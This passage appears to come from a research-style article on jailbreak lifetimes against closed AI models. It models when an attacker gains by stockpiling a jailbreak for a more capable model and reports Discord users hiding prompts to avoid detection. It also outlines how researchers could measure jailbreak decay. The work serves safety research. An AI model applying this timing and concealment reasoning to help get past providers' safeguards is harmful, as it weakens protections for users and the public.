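A jailbreak can also keep working on an old version of a closed model, but only while the company offers that version. In 2023, developers could keep using the March version of GPT-3.5 after newer ones came out by requesting it by name. OpenAI could end that access by withdrawing the version, which a company can't do once it has released a model's weights.

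Researchers can compare results from different years more reliably if the model judging them stays the same. Chao and colleagues chose an open-weight Llama model as their judge partly because GPT-4, which was about as accurate, could change without notice.

### When an attacker would use a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak for a closed model can use it now or save it for a more capable model. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of this choice. Using the jailbreak makes it easier for the company to discover, but if the attacker waits too long, somebody else may report it or a new version may block it.

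Let $\Delta$ be the number of months the attacker waits and $h$ the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working halves. That chance is then

$$2^{-\Delta/h}$$

Let $\tau$ be the number of months in which the models' capabilities double. The model assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a working jailbreak, so one that is worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, compared with using it now, is

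$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

$$\Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about 0.69 times the doubling time. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI models can complete. The half-life must therefore be longer than about three months.

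| Assumed half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | Almost 7 years | 39% | 7.8 times |

The half-life is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The five-year row uses the median time, about five years, that the post cites for how long secret software flaws last before someone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks may last much less time, since companies replace their models much more often than every five years.

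The 2023 results also suggest that jailbreaks don't stop working at a steady rate, so a constant half-life doesn't fit them well. Fitting one to the average success rates on GPT-3.5 gives more than nine years for March to June, but 54 days for June to November. Jailbreaks apparently survive for a while and then fail together when a new version or safeguard arrives. An attacker who expects this would pay more attention to the next release date than to an average lifetime. A half-life also can't describe a jailbreak that fails on one version and works again on the next, which the weaker January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 makes plausible.

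The results also depend heavily on how the value grows. If it doubled every 4.3 months instead of rising by equal steps, an attacker would do best to wait forever if the jailbreak's half-life were longer than 4.3 months, and to act at once if it were shorter. Neither version includes the risk that the attacker gets caught or loses interest.

The post concludes that tests may overestimate today's safeguards, because the strongest attackers could be saving their jailbreaks for better models. There is some evidence that people keep jailbreaks secret. One family of jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues followed took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. But they were hiding prompts they could already use, which is different from saving them for a better model.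 The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example.

### What a lifetime study would record

To measure how long jailbreaks last, researchers would need to send the same prompts to the same services on a fixed schedule and keep testing each prompt after it first fails. The table lists what they should record.

| Record | Reason |
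|---|---|
| Each prompt's success rate before the study starts | A prompt that works 15% of the time often fails several times in a row without a patch |
| Dates when someone first used, reported and published the prompt | Published prompts probably fail sooner than secret ones |
| Exact model version, settings, account and safeguard messages | The prompt may fail on only one version or account |
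| Results for plain harmful requests and harmless ones | A service that refuses everything has not fixed a particular jailbreak |
| Results for reworded prompts | The wording may fail while the technique still works |
| Results on a downloaded open-weight model | Its weights can't change, so a shift there points to a fault in the test or the judge |
| Withdrawn models and banned accounts | These end the record for reasons other than a patch |

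The more often researchers test a jailbreak, the more precisely they can tell when it stopped working. Weekly tests would narrow the date to within seven days, while tests on the three versions of GPT-3.5 leave a gap of 146 days. Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a success rate below a tenth of the original.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Sending 100 prompts 20 times a week for a year takes 104,000 attempts, slightly fewer than the 107,250 questions that Shen and colleagues prepared for their tests. A prompt that works 30% of the time would fail all 20 attempts by chance in about one week out of 1,250. Across 5,200 weekly checks, about four prompts would still wrongly appear to have stopped working, so the researchers should repeat any failed check the next day. They would also need the companies' permission, because an ordinary account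 that sent thousands of jailbreaks would probably be banned within the year.
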